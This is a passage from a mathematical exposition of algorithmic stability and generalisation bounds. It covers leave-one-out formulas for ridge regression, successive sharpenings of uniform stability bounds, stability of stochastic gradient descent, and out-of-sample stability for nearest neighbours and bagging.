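Train without point i, and let p be the resulting prediction at xᵢ. Now put the point back with the label p instead of yᵢ. The predictor stays the same, because it already fits this point perfectly and minimises the rest of the objective. But this is also the full data set with one label moved from yᵢ to p, so the fitted value must be ŷᵢ + gᵢ(p − yᵢ). Setting that equal to p and solving gives

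yᵢ − p = eᵢ/(1 − gᵢ).

*Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives the same identity by matrix algebra. It also shows that deleting point i subtracts G⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − gᵢ) from the coefficients w. Both formulas hold for any data if the total penalty nλ stays the same after the deletion. In *Ridge Regularization* (2020), Hastie writes the fitted values for kernels as a matrix times the labels. This matrix, whose diagonal entries are the leverages, is 𝐊(𝐊 + nλI)⁻¹ in the present notation, where 𝐊 holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs.

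An example with five points and a single input shows how the two factors combine. With λ = 0.1, fitting all five points gives w = 0.756.

| Input | Label | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Fall in w on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.051 | 0.015 | −0.052 | −0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.210 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.133 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.296 | 0.237 | 0.387 | 0.115 |
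| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.370 | 0.071 | 0.026 |

The last point has the highest leverage, but its residual is small, so deleting it changes little. Deleting the fourth point has the largest effect. It moves predictions for inputs in [−1, 1] by at most 0.115, while the worst-case theory (with the halved limit on predictions) allows 5.2, about 45 times as much. If we copy each point 2,000 times, so that n = 10,000, deleting one copy of the fourth point moves predictions by at most 0.000044, while the theory allows 0.0026, about 60 times as much. Both figures shrink roughly like 1/n. The gap between them is consistent with the theory, because uniform stability has to cover the worst sample, and the sample with all inputs at 0.3 is much worse than this one.

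In *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, Lee and Zhang (2025) give bounds that use a separate Lipschitz constant for each point instead of the largest one. For a linear model, a prediction at an input with a small norm gets a smaller bound than one at an input with a large norm. When they add a point and divide by n + 1 instead of n, the bound also includes the average Lipschitz constant of the old points, because the weights of those points in the objective change too.

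The exact formula also gives a much better bound on the expected gap. Each leverage is at most κ²/(κ² + nλ), so a leave-one-out residual is at most 1 + κ²/(nλ) times as large as the ordinary residual. With κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the two residuals differ by at most 0.1 per cent, and their squares by at most about 0.2 per cent. The expected leave-one-out error equals the expected risk of a predictor trained on one point fewer with the same total penalty, so that risk is at most about 0.2 per cent above the expected training error. For labels in [0, 1] the training error is at most 1, so the gap is at most about 0.002, compared with 0.027 from uniform stability.

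Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a similar result for any convex, non-negative loss whose slope changes at a limited rate, again without assuming anything about the range of the predictions. In the same example, their result limits the expected gap to 9.6 per cent of the expected training error. This limit is far looser for ridge regression, but the result covers many losses for which no exact formula exists. Neither result replaces uniform stability where a guarantee must hold with high probability.

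### A penalty on the sum of the losses

Many authors, Hastie among them, write ridge regression with a sum instead of an average:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + Λ‖w‖².

Dividing by n does not change the minimiser, so this is the earlier objective with λ = Λ/n. If an analyst keeps Λ fixed while collecting more data, λ shrinks, and the general bound σ²κ²/(λn) becomes σ²κ²/Λ, which does not depend on the sample size. Ndiaye (2022), in *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets*, uses a sum of losses and obtains bounds with no factor of 1/n, while Lee and Zhang use the average and obtain a factor of 1/(n + 1). Copying a stability constant from one paper into software that follows the other convention therefore introduces an error of a factor of about n.

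The worst case does not improve with more training points. Let Λ = 1, and let every input be 0 except for one point with input 1 and label 1. Then w = 1/2. Replacing that point with one at input 0 gives w = 0, so the prediction at input 1 changes by 1/2, regardless of the number of training points.

For squared loss, the worst case even grows with n, because a smaller λ allows larger predictions and so a larger σ. With Λ = 1 and 10,000 points that all have input 0.01 and label 1, w is 50. Changing one point's input to −1 lowers w to 33.

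Data like these are unusual. If the inputs vary in every direction, the entries of XᵀX grow in proportion to n, and a typical leverage falls like 1/n even if Λ is fixed. The leverages always add up to less than the number of coefficients, so with 10 coefficients and 10,000 points their average is below 0.001. Ridge regression with a fixed Λ can therefore have good stability on ordinary data, but it no longer has a guarantee that holds for every sample.

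### The price of stability

We can make γ as small as we like by increasing λ, but this also pulls the predictor towards zero. In the five-point example, the training error is 0.014 with no penalty, 0.027 at λ = 0.1 and 0.196 at λ = 1. The largest change in w from deleting a point goes from 0.106 to 0.115 and then to 0.083. It rises at first because deleting the fourth point has a larger effect. The penalty nearly doubles that point's residual, from 0.158 to 0.296, which outweighs the drop in its leverage from 0.29 to 0.24. The sensitivity on a given data set can therefore rise with λ, even though the worst-case bound falls steadily.

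A penalty can be worth using even though it raises the training error. Hastie simulated a linear model with 54 inputs and only 100 observations. The unpenalised coefficients were unbiased but highly variable, and a suitable penalty brought them much closer to the true values and improved the predictions. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that the training errors of a stable algorithm should not exceed the noise in the data.

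We can make the trade-off precise for losses with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Let h* be any predictor fixed in advance. Since A(S) minimises the objective, its training error is at most Rₙ(h*) + λ‖h*‖². Taking expectations and adding the bound on the expected gap gives

E[R(A(S))] ≤ R(h*) + λ‖h*‖² + σ²κ²/(λn).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this inequality with their doubled constant in the last term. The second term comes from the penalty and the third from instability. With σκ = 1, ‖h*‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, these two terms add up to 0.101 at λ = 0.1, 0.02 at λ = 0.01 and 0.101 again at λ = 0.001. The best λ is σκ/(‖h*‖√n). If the losses are summed rather than averaged, this corresponds to a penalty coefficient that grows like √n.

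Since ‖h*‖ is unknown, analysts usually choose λ from the data, often by minimising the leave-one-out error. For ridge regression, the exact formula makes this error quick to compute. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019), which credits the formula to Golub and colleagues (1979), describes the procedure as minimising residuals with weights that depend on leverage. A single observation can then also affect the predictor through the choice of λ, and the constants for a fixed λ do not account for this effect. The bounds still apply if the analyst fixes the candidate values of λ in advance and divides δ by the number of candidates.

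At λ = 0.01, the best value in the example, the expected risk is within 0.02 of that of h*. But γ then equals 1/√n, where the classical bound gives no information.

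## How tight the uniform stability bounds are

When γ = 1/√n, the classical high-probability bound is useless because it has an extra factor of √n. Four papers removed this factor step by step between 2018 and 2026.

### Where the factor √n comes from

Suppose that half the population is marked, and that an algorithm's loss at every point rises by γ for each marked point in its training sample. The number of marked points varies by about √n from one sample to the next, so the loss varies by about γ√n. Training points and new points have the same loss, so the gap between the risk and the training error is always zero. The 2002 proof does not account for this cancellation. It adds the largest possible change in the risk to the largest possible change in the training error, as if the two moved in opposite directions whenever a training point is replaced.

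To see what is left after the cancellation, let c̄(z) be the loss at z averaged over all the samples that the algorithm might have received, and let d(z) = c(A(S), z) − c̄(z). With Z a new point, the gap splits into two parts:

stability error = E[d(Z)] − (1/n) Σᵢ d(zᵢ),
sampling error = E[c̄(Z)] − (1/n) Σᵢ c̄(zᵢ).

Only the stability error is hard to bound. The function c̄ does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), as it would for a predictor fixed in advance.

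Bousquet and colleagues explain why the gap should be small. Up to an error of 2γ, it is the average of n terms gᵢ, one for each training point. Each gᵢ is the risk minus the loss at zᵢ after training with zᵢ replaced by a random point, averaged over the replacement. Since zᵢ is not used in this training, gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ when the other points stay fixed. For i ≠ j, E[gᵢgⱼ] is at most 4γ², because only the part of gᵢ that depends on zⱼ and the part of gⱼ that depends on zᵢ contribute, and neither exceeds 2γ. The terms are thus nearly uncorrelated, and their average has a root mean square of at most √(4γ² + M²/n). The 2002 argument does not use this low correlation, so apart from the sampling error it would give the same bound if all n terms were copies of a single variable.

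Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, first used an argument of this kind and showed that for M = 1 the mean square of the gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality then keeps the gap below 0.19 with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 2.5 from the classical bound. But δ is again outside the logarithm, so the bound rises to 1.9 at δ = 0.0005. The later work aims for a logarithmic dependence on δ without the factor √n.

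### Four improvements

The same 2018 paper gives a first answer, with a stability term of √(γM ln(1/δ)). The proof considers many runs of the algorithm on independent samples and a random rule that picks a run whose gap is close to the largest. The rule comes from differential privacy (the theory of releasing statistics without revealing any individual's data) and is itself stable. The chosen run therefore has a small expected gap, so the largest gap is also small on average. If a single gap were large with probability δ, at least one of 1/δ runs would probably have a large gap, which would contradict the bound on the largest gap.

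A year later Feldman and Vondrák found a simpler way to derive that term and then improved it. They hold all but n′ of the points fixed, which leaves a γ-stable algorithm on n′ points, and the classical argument then gives roughly γ√n′ + M/√n′. The best choice, n′ = M/γ, gives 2√(γM). With γ = 0.01 and M = 1, n′ is 100 and each term is 0.1. To improve the bound, they reduce M. Once the other points are fixed, the loss at any z usually stays within about γ√n′ of its average over the n′ free points. They subtract that average and clip the remainder, which leaves a function with a much smaller range, and then apply the argument again. About ln n rounds reduce the stability term to γ ln n ln(n/δ).

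Bousquet and colleagues replaced the recursion with a short calculation. They divide the sample into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on down to single points, and average out the influence of the other points on gᵢ one block at a time. Averaging out a neighbouring block of m points changes gᵢ by about γ√m. Once the points outside a block of m points are fixed, the changes for the points inside it are independent, so their sum grows like √m · γ√m = γm. The n/m blocks of that size together contribute γn, which is γ after division by n. Every block size contributes the same amount, and there are about log₂ n sizes, or 14 for n = 10,000, which gives the factor ln n in the stability term γ ln n ln(1/δ).

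It was not known whether the remaining logarithm was necessary until Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in 2026. They write the dependent part of the sum as contributions from pairs of points, each measuring how much replacing point j changes the term for point i. They then treat all n(n − 1) pairs together as one pair drawn at random, instead of going through the block sizes. For this random pair they prove two estimates, one for its mean square and one for the probability of large values. Neither estimate gets worse as the number of pairs grows, and interpolating between them gives a stability term of γ ln(1/δ). Some other bounds from 2026, for particular algorithms, still contain the logarithm, such as the one that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* for training spread over several machines that exchange parameters with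 their neighbours.

The table gives the stability terms for n = 10,000, γ = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. For comparison, the sampling term M√(ln(1/δ)/n) is 0.017.

| Source | Stability term | Value | Order if γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 1.73 | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2018) | √(γM ln(1/δ)) | 0.17 | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2019) | γ ln n ln(n/δ) | 1.12 | (ln n)²/√n |
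| Bousquet and colleagues | γ ln n ln(1/δ) | 0.28 | (ln n)/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.030 | 1/√n |

The 2018 term is smaller here than those from the next two improvements to the theory, although it shrinks more slowly as n grows. If γ = 1/√n and δ stays at 0.05, the term of Bousquet and colleagues drops below the 2018 term only at about 200,000 points, and the 2019 term only at about 17 billion.

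Constants change the ranking again. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's 2026 theorem has a stability term of 84γ ln(e²/δ), which makes their bound about 4.2 in this example, against 2.6 for the 2018 bound and 2.5 for the classical one. With γ = 1/√n, their bound becomes smaller than the classical one at about 30,000 points and falls below 1 at about 180,000. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the 2018 second-moment bound gives 0.19, the only useful value at n = 10,000. The Chebyshev bound also remains smaller than the 2026 bound at every larger sample size unless δ is below about 1 in 70,000. The second-moment bound is therefore still the best of these for an analyst who wants 95 per cent confidence.

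### Lower bounds

No valid bound can have a stability term much below γ. Suppose an algorithm's loss is reduced by γ at its training points and unchanged elsewhere. Replacing one training point changes the loss by at most γ anywhere, but on continuous data the gap is γ plus the sampling error. If γ = 0.01 and the loss is otherwise near 0 or near 1 with equal probability, the gap exceeds 0.018 on 5 per cent of samples of 10,000. The Chebyshev bound of 0.19 is therefore at most about ten times larger than necessary.

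Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave the first formal result of this kind. Their data points lie along 4n² perpendicular directions, so a sample of n points rarely contains two along the same one. Each direction has a positive and a negative point, and the task is to reproduce the point itself. The algorithm moves its prediction a distance of order γ towards the sign it has seen, which improves predictions on the training data but helps and harms equally often on new data. Half the points are also twice as far from the origin as the others, and chance imbalances between near and far points produce the sampling error. With probability at least 3/64, the generalisation gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n).

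As for the dependence on δ, Bousquet and colleagues had shown that sums with the properties of the gᵢ can reach nγ ln(1/δ), though these sums did not come from a learning algorithm. For example, if each point has a coin toss sᵢ = ±1, and gᵢ is γsᵢ times the sum of the other tosses, then the gᵢ add up to γ(T² − n), where T is the total of all the tosses. Since T² exceeds n ln(1/δ) with a probability that is roughly a power of δ, the average of the gᵢ can reach the order of γ ln(1/δ).

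Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen built an algorithm that behaves in this way. Every data point has a very large number of yes-or-no attributes, each of which holds for half the population. When more than three quarters of the training points happen to share an attribute, the algorithm lowers the loss for all points with that attribute, by an amount proportional to the excess. There are enough attributes for such an accident to be fairly likely. Each additional training point above the threshold makes the accident at most about eight times rarer and adds at least γ/8 to the gap, until the reduction reaches its cap. The result is a single learning problem in which, for every p ≥ 1,

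P(gap ≥ (1/256) · min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p).

Setting p = ln(1/δ) gives the same expression as the upper bound, which settles the order of the worst case, though the constants 84 and 1/256 are far apart. We can infer little from this about any particular algorithm. For example, ridge regression can have a gap far smaller than its γ.

### Excess risk

Once γ is well below M/√n, further stability does not improve the bound, because the sampling term remains. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, point out that this term is present even for an algorithm that ignores its data. The generalisation gap is the difference between an average over n points and an expectation, and the average varies from sample to sample.

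The sampling term shrinks if the losses vary little. The 2026 bound replaces M² with the variance of the loss on new data and adds a term of order M/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, a risk of 0.01 implies a variance below 0.01, which reduces the sampling term in the table's example from 0.017 to about 0.002.

The *excess risk*, which is the risk of the trained predictor A(S) minus the lowest risk in the class, avoids this problem. Most of the randomness in the sample affects the losses of A(S) and the best predictor h* in the same way, so it cancels when we compare them on the same sample.

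Strong convexity makes this precise. Suppose that each loss is L-Lipschitz in the coefficients w and remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖w‖². A predictor with excess risk r then satisfies ‖w − w*‖² ≤ 2r/μ, where w* belongs to h*, so its losses differ from those of h* by at most 2L²r/μ in mean square. The closer the predictor is to the best one, the less noise there is in the comparison. If sampling error were the only source of excess risk, we would have, up to constants,

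r ≤ √(2L²r ln(1/δ)/(μn)), and hence r ≤ 2L² ln(1/δ)/(μn).

The minimiser's stability is also of order L²/(μn), so including it does not change the rate. With L = 1, μ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last expression is 0.006.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved this rate, with an extra factor of ln n, for any method that minimises the training error, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor. Together these results answer a question that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan asked in 2009. Before them, a rate of 1/n for this setting in general was known only on average. Markov's inequality converts such a bound into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but multiplies it by 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05, instead of ln(1/δ), which is about 3.

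The 1/n rate requires a μ that does not shrink with n. When the strong convexity comes only from a penalty, the best penalty strength is of order 1/√n, so 1/(μn) is also of order 1/√n. For this case, Feldman and Vondrák showed that, with high probability, the excess risk is at most of order ln(n/δ)/√n. The classical bound could not give this guarantee for ridge-type methods at their best penalty.

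### Stochastic gradient descent

Most large models are trained with an algorithm that never computes an exact minimiser. Stochastic gradient descent starts from some coefficients w₀ and at step t picks a training point at random and moves against the gradient of its loss:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ ∇c(wₜ, z), with step size αₜ.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, showed how to bound its stability by running it twice, on S and on Sⁱ, with the same random choices. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick the same data point. If the loss is convex and its gradient has Lipschitz constant β, a step of size at most 2/β cannot then move the two runs further apart. With probability 1/n they pick the point that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2αₜL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

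γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ αₜ.

Here γ limits the change in the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and steps of 0.01, one pass through the data gives γ ≤ 0.02 and ten passes give γ ≤ 0.2. Stopping early therefore acts much like a regularisation penalty, giving more stability but a higher training error. Under strong convexity, each step also brings the runs closer together, and γ stays of order 1/n however long training lasts.

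For general convex losses, the best compromise again has γ of order 1/√n, so Hardt and colleagues could bound the gap only on average. Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound gave the first nearly optimal high-probability guarantee for several passes over the data. They also showed that a run's stability seldom differs much from its average over the random choices.

Hardt and colleagues suggest that practitioners design models for fast training, since fewer steps mean a smaller gap. But a method that needs fewer steps is not necessarily more stable. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method converges faster than plain gradient descent on smooth convex losses, but its γ can grow exponentially with the number of steps, according to the review in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026).

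Without convexity, even a step on the same data point can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + βαₜ. Over all steps, these factors multiply to about exp(β Σₜ αₜ). For gradient descent with infinitely small steps over a training time t, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) bounds the distance by 2Lt/n for convex losses and (2L/(βn))(e^(βt) − 1) for non-convex ones. With L = β = 1, n = 10,000 and t = 10, the convex bound is 0.002 and the non-convex bound is 4.4.

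Two things limit how far apart the runs move in Hardt and colleagues' analysis. The runs are identical until they first sample the differing point, which happens within the first m steps with probability at most m/n. If the step sizes also shrink like 1/t, they are already small by then, and the gap between the runs grows as a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially. With αₜ = 1/t, L = β = M = 1 and 10,000 steps on 10,000 points, this argument gives a γ of about 0.03.

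But such steps soon become too small to train with. The first 10,000 add up to less than 10, and the next 990,000 add less than 5.

### Large neural networks

Researchers disagree about whether stability can explain why large neural networks perform well on new data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* reports recent progress towards optimal rates for non-convex models, including neural networks. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses uniform stability to derive bounds for deep networks trained with a method that also uses curvature. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that uniform stability, a worst-case condition, can be too strong for large non-convex models, and *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) reports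 that stability has had limited success with deep networks so far.

There has been progress on one part of the dispute, the step size. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier and found that steps proportional to 1/√t gave faster training and better accuracy than steps proportional to 1/t. They also proved a bound on the expected gap that allows steps of order 1/√t. The bound covers networks whose output is multiplied by a power of s when all the weights are multiplied by s > 0, so the predicted label depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Under the loss they use, the weights shrink during training in such a way that steps of order 1/√t in the weights can amount to steps of order 1/t in the direction, and the older argument works for steps of that size.

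However, their theorem assumes that the training loss never falls below half the lowest achievable risk, which excludes networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. A better proof could not include them, because γ is at least the expected risk when the training error is zero. If a training procedure reaches zero error even on labels decided by coin tosses, its risk on such data is at least 1/2, so γ is at least 1/2. Because γ must hold for every sample, the same value applies when the labels are clean, even though the network may then predict very well.

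Limiting the number of steps is one way to keep stochastic gradient descent uniformly stable. Whenever Hardt and colleagues' bound on γ is below 1/2, it implies that stochastic gradient descent cannot fit coin-toss labels in that many steps. Uniform stability can therefore explain generalisation in networks that learn quickly and stop, but not in procedures that continue until they fit any labels they are given.

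For interpolating algorithms, Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing the risk with the leave-one-out error instead of the training error, and redefining stability to ignore test points that belong to the training set. They add that proving useful stability of this kind for realistic ones would take more work.

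## Out-of-sample stability: sensitivity at a fresh test point

An algorithm that perfectly fits noisy labels is not uniformly stable at its own training points. This need not matter when forecasting the price of a new flat, which was never in the sample. Out-of-sample stability measures sensitivity only at new points. Nearest neighbours and averages of resampled predictors both have it, and it is strong enough to support prediction intervals based on leave-one-out residuals.

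### One deleted point

Let S∖i be the sample without zᵢ, where i is a position drawn at random, and let Z = (X, Y) be a new data point. The score of a predictor f at Z is s(f, Z) = |Y − f(X)|. An algorithm has out-of-sample stability (ν, t) if

P(|s(A(S), Z) − s(A(S∖i), Z)| ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ν.

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, state the condition for the prediction instead of the score. Their condition implies the one for the score, because moving a prediction by at most t changes the absolute residual by at most t. The converse fails, since a prediction that moves from 1 above the response to 1 below it has the same score. For randomized algorithms, they train both predictors with the same random seed.

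The probability is taken over the sample, the deleted position and the new point, so ν and t depend on the distribution of the data as well as on the algorithm and n. Uniform stability does not depend on the distribution.

The idea goes back to Devroye and Wagner. Their 1979 bound uses the probability that a decision changes, which for predicted labels is the smallest ν possible at t = 0. Bousquet and Elisseeff's hypothesis stability h instead bounds the average change in the loss. Kutin and Niyogi note that the term "hypothesis stability" has had more than one meaning.

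Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, regard the average and probability forms of stability as essentially equivalent for bounded responses. If the loss is the score and lies between 0 and 1, then (ν, t) stability implies h ≤ t + ν. Conversely, Markov's inequality gives ν ≤ h/t for any t > 0. For example, if h = 0.0001, the score changes by more than 0.01 with probability at most 0.01.

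### Test points inside the training data

We can also compare A(S) and A(S∖i) at a training point. This measures *in-sample stability* at a point zⱼ that both predictors were trained on, and *mixed stability* at zᵢ, which only A(S) was trained on. Several authors, including Barber and colleagues in their work on the jackknife+, instead use "in-sample" for the mixed case.

The mixed case determines the generalisation gap, because the expected gap equals the average drop in loss at a point when that point joins the sample. Liang and Barber point out that this drop is usually large for algorithms that overfit, such as linear regression with very many inputs, even if they are stable in the other two senses. They add that if the drop were small, training residuals would be enough to set the width of a prediction interval, without conformal or cross-validation methods.

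Some algorithms have good mixed stability. Lee and Zhang bound it for stochastic gradient descent on convex losses. With a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data and all Lipschitz constants equal to 1, adding a point to the training data changes any score by at most 0.01. Their bound for replacing a point is twice as large, because adding a point adds one step per pass, whereas replacing a point can reverse a step.

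### An algorithm that memorises

The following algorithm separates out-of-sample stability from mixed stability. It returns the stored label at an input in the training sample and the mean of the training labels at any other input. Suppose the labels lie in [0, 1] and the inputs have a continuous distribution, so no input occurs twice.

A new input then receives the mean label. Deleting zᵢ moves this mean by |yᵢ − m|/n, where m is the mean of the other labels. That is at most 1/n, so the algorithm has out-of-sample stability (0, 1/n), as good as the plain mean predictor. It also has perfect in-sample stability, because deleting one point doesn't change the other stored labels. But at the deleted point, the prediction changes from yᵢ to m. If the labels are coin tosses between 0 and 1, it moves by about 1/2, however large n is.

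The training error is zero whatever the labels are. With coin-toss labels, the risk under squared loss is about 0.25, so the gap between the two is also about 0.25 and does not shrink with more data. Out-of-sample stability therefore cannot guarantee that the training error is close to the risk.

The leave-one-out error, by contrast, is accurate. It is the average of (yᵢ − m)² over the sample, and with 10,000 coin tosses it is within 0.001 of 0.25 on almost every sample.

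This holds more generally. Each term in the leave-one-out error is the loss at a point that the predictor has not seen, so its expectation is the expected risk after training on n − 1 points. Hypothesis stability keeps this expectation within h of the expected risk of A(S). To show that the terms also average out, we compare two of them, at zᵢ and zⱼ. Deleting both points from both training sets changes each loss by only about h on average. Both losses then come from the same predictor and, with the other n − 2 points held fixed, are independent with mean equal to its risk. The errors at different points are therefore nearly uncorrelated, and the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the risk is of order M²/n + Mh.

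Out-of-sample stability is enough for this argument because we compare predictors only at points outside their training sets. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) draws the same distinction for nearest neighbours and bagging, where the leave-one-out error provably estimates the prediction error but the training error may not reflect it.

### Nearest neighbours under one deletion

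The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm has out-of-sample stability (k/n, 0). To prove this, we fix the sample and a new input x, and break ties in distance by random numbers attached to the training points. A randomly chosen training point is one of the k nearest to x with probability k/n. If it is not, the prediction does not change.

The argument holds for each sample and each x separately, so it requires no assumption about the distribution, not even independence. It applies to both averages and majority votes.

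Deleting one data point changes an average of responses in [0, 1] by at most 1/k, so the algorithm also has stability (0, 1/k). With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the prediction changes at all with probability at most 0.01, and it never changes by more than 0.01.

For k = 1 the first guarantee is even stronger, with ν = 0.0001, although one-nearest-neighbour memorises its sample. In the earlier example with one label in ten flipped, its leave-one-out error on average matches the true error of about 18 per cent, because both measure how often a label differs from that of the nearest other point.

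### Uniform stability is stronger

If deleting any one training point changes the score by at most η at every input, the same bound holds at a new test point, so the algorithm has out-of-sample stability (0, η). For ridge regression with inputs in [−1, 1], labels in [0, 1], λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the worst-case theory gives (0, 0.0026), provided the total penalty nλ stays the same after the deletion.

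This implication requires uniform stability under deletion. A bound γ for replacement is not enough, and the earlier algorithm that predicts 0 for even sample sizes and 1 for odd ones is a counterexample. A replacement bound does imply the analogous out-of-sample property for replacement. The distinction matters little for most practical algorithms, because their predictions do not jump when n changes by one.

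The converse fails for two reasons. The memorising algorithm is unstable only at the deleted point, which out-of-sample stability does not test. One-nearest-neighbour is also unstable at new inputs close to the deleted point, but a randomly deleted point is rarely the nearest to a new input. Jiang and colleagues make both comparisons when they call their condition, which deletes runs of points, weaker than uniform stability.

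### Bagging

Many accurate algorithms, such as deep decision trees, are unstable even at new points. In 1996, Leo Breiman proposed a general remedy called *bagging* (short for bootstrap aggregating). It trains the same base algorithm on many random resamples of the data, called bags, and averages the predictions. Random forests are bagged decision trees. In the version easiest to analyse, each bag consists of m of the n points, drawn without replacement.

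Soloff and colleagues proved that bagging stabilises any base algorithm whose predictions lie in [0, 1]. Let p = m/n be the share of the data in each bag, and suppose for now that we average over all possible bags. The bagged algorithm then has out-of-sample stability (ν, t) whenever

ν t² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

With half-size bags and n = 500, the right-hand side is about 0.0005. Deleting a random point therefore changes the prediction by more than 0.10 with probability at most 0.05. The table gives the value of t at ν = 0.05 for other cases.

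| Sample size | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0067 |

Smaller bags give more stability, but each predictor then learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

The proof is short. Fix the data and a test input. Let f_r be the prediction from bag r, and f̄ the average over all bags. A bag drawn after the deletion of point i is simply a bag that happens to omit i, so the new bagged prediction f̄∖i is the average of f_r over such bags. Since a bag omits i with probability 1 − p,

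f̄ − f̄∖i = E[(f̄ − f_r) · 1{i ∉ r}] / (1 − p).

Suppose that deleting any one of some k points would move the prediction by more than t, and let sᵢ = ±1 be the sign of f̄ − f̄∖i for each of them. Multiplying by the signs and adding up gives

k t ≤ E[(f̄ − f_r) · Σ sᵢ 1{i ∉ r}] / (1 − p).

The expectation on the right is a covariance, because f̄ − f_r has mean zero, so it cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of f_r is at most 1/2, since predictions lie in [0, 1]. The standard deviation of the sum is at most √(k p(1 − p) n/(n − 1)), since the omissions of different points are almost independent. The right-hand side therefore grows at most like √k, while the left-hand side grows like k, so k cannot be large. Squaring both sides and dividing by kn gives the theorem, with ν = k/n.

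Like the proof for nearest neighbours, this one treats each data set and test input separately, so it covers dependent data and even test points that an adversary selects. It does not limit the effect of the most influential point, which can be as large as p. Earlier analyses often controlled this worst case, which required the bags to shrink relative to the sample. Limiting the worst-case change to 0.01 with n = 10,000, for example, would allow only 100 points per bag.

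Bagging also does not make the training error reliable. Suppose we bag the memorising algorithm, with each bag holding half the training set. At a training input, half the bags return the stored label yᵢ, and the others return means that average to m, the mean of the other labels. The residual is therefore exactly half of yᵢ − m, so the training error under squared loss is about a quarter of the true error. This is better than the zero training error without bagging, but still badly misleading.

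Soloff and colleagues also show that the theorem is nearly as strong as possible. They use a base algorithm that returns 1 if a bag contains more than its proportional share of certain marked points, and 0 otherwise, so a single point can change the output on many bags at once. For n = 500, half-size bags and ν = 0.05, this example rules out any general guarantee with t below about 0.076, while the theorem guarantees 0.10.

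In practice we can only average over a limited number B of bags, which adds random error. For n = 500, about 880 half-size bags are enough to guarantee (0.10, 0.20), twice the ideal values of both ν and t. The same guarantee for n = 10,000 takes about 17,500 bags. The required number grows in proportion to n, which Soloff and colleagues admit is typically unrealistic.

If the predictions have no fixed bounds, t scales with how much they vary between bags. A few extreme predictions can make that variation large, so an alternative is to clip each bag's prediction to the range of the observed labels. On exchangeable data, clipping adds only 2/n to ν, because the range changes only if the deleted point has the largest or smallest label.

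In simulations with 10,000 bags, each half the size of the dataset, bagging greatly stabilised regression trees of depth up to 50 and an almost unpenalised logistic regression with 200 inputs and 500 data points. With 1,000 data points, the logistic regression was already stable without bagging, and bagging kept it about as stable even though each bag had only 500 points.

The advantage of averaging grows when several points are deleted together. Deleting m points one after another changes a prediction by at most the sum of the m single changes. Liang and Barber found this sum to be fairly accurate for nearest neighbours but much too high for ridge regression, trees and random forests. For bagging with half-size bags, they prove a limit on the average change that grows only like √m. With n = 10,000 and very many bags, the limit is 0.005 for one point and 0.05 for a hundred, whereas adding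 up a hundred single-point limits would give 0.5. Jiang and colleagues note that the single-deletion results also extend to runs of neighbouring points.

### Testing a black box

An analyst who does not want to use bagging might hope to test experimentally whether an algorithm is stable. Kim and Barber studied what such tests can achieve when the analyst can run the algorithm on any data, whether real, resampled or simulated, but cannot inspect how it works. They require a test to be valid for every algorithm and distribution, meaning that if the algorithm is not (ν, t)-stable, the test certifies it as stable with probability at most α.

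The obvious test divides N labelled points into groups of n. On each group, the analyst trains with and without one of the points and checks whether the prediction at a fresh input changes by more than t. Let ν* be the true probability of such a change. With few groups, the test can certify the algorithm only if no group shows a change, and the probability of certification is

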